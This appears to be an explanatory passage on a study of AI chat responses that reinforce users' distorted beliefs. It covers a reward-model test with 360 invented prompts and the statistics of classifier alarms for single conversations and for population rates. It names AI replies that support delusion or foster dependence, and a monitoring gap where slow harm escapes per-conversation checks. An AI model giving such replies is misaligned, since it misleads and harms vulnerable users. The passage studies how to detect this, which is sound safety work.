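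High ratings do not necessarily make a model worse in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They gave Claude 360 invented prompts designed to invite harmful replies, then had the reward model choose among up to 32 responses to each. Choosing from more responses did not substantially change the share of chosen responses that supported distortion. The reward model didn't strongly favor such responses or reliably reject them. The AI judge that classified the responses was inconsistent, so a small effect is hard to rule out.

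### Alarms about one conversation and about a population

An alarm about one conversation is useful if it is likely to be true, but even when most individual flags are false, they can support a useful alarm about a population rate, provided the error rates stay the same.

Suppose again that the true severe rate is 0.026% and false flags add 0.05 percentage points. Only about a third of flagged conversations are severe, so a company should check each one before acting on it. If the true rate then doubles, the flag rate would rise by more than seven standard errors between two samples of 1.5 million conversations each, and the company could be almost certain that it had increased. A conversation flagged after the rise would still have only about a 51% chance of being severe.

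A population alarm is more vulnerable to small changes in the classifier's errors. If false flags increased from 1 in 2,000 conversations to 1 in 1,500 while the true rate stayed the same, the observed rate would rise by about 22%. With two samples of 1.5 million conversations, that difference would be five standard errors. The probability that any one flag was correct would fall only from 34% to 28%.

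Sharma and colleagues avoided one source of such changes by applying the same classification system to every month's conversations. But the classifier can still make more errors when the conversations change, for example if more users write fiction that it mistakes for real delusions. To detect this, reviewers would need to check fresh samples of flagged and unflagged conversations in each period, because anchor conversations contain none of the new material.

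The two alarms also call for different responses. A confirmed flag on one conversation may justify helping that user or excluding the rating from training. A rise in the population rate doesn't identify which users need help, but it may justify delaying a model while the company checks for changes in the classifier, the users and the topics.

Neither alarm reliably detects harm that builds up slowly in one person. The study analyzed each conversation separately, and Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges. Someone could have dozens of conversations that each look mild but together make them dependent on the AI's judgment. Detecting this would require following the same users over time.
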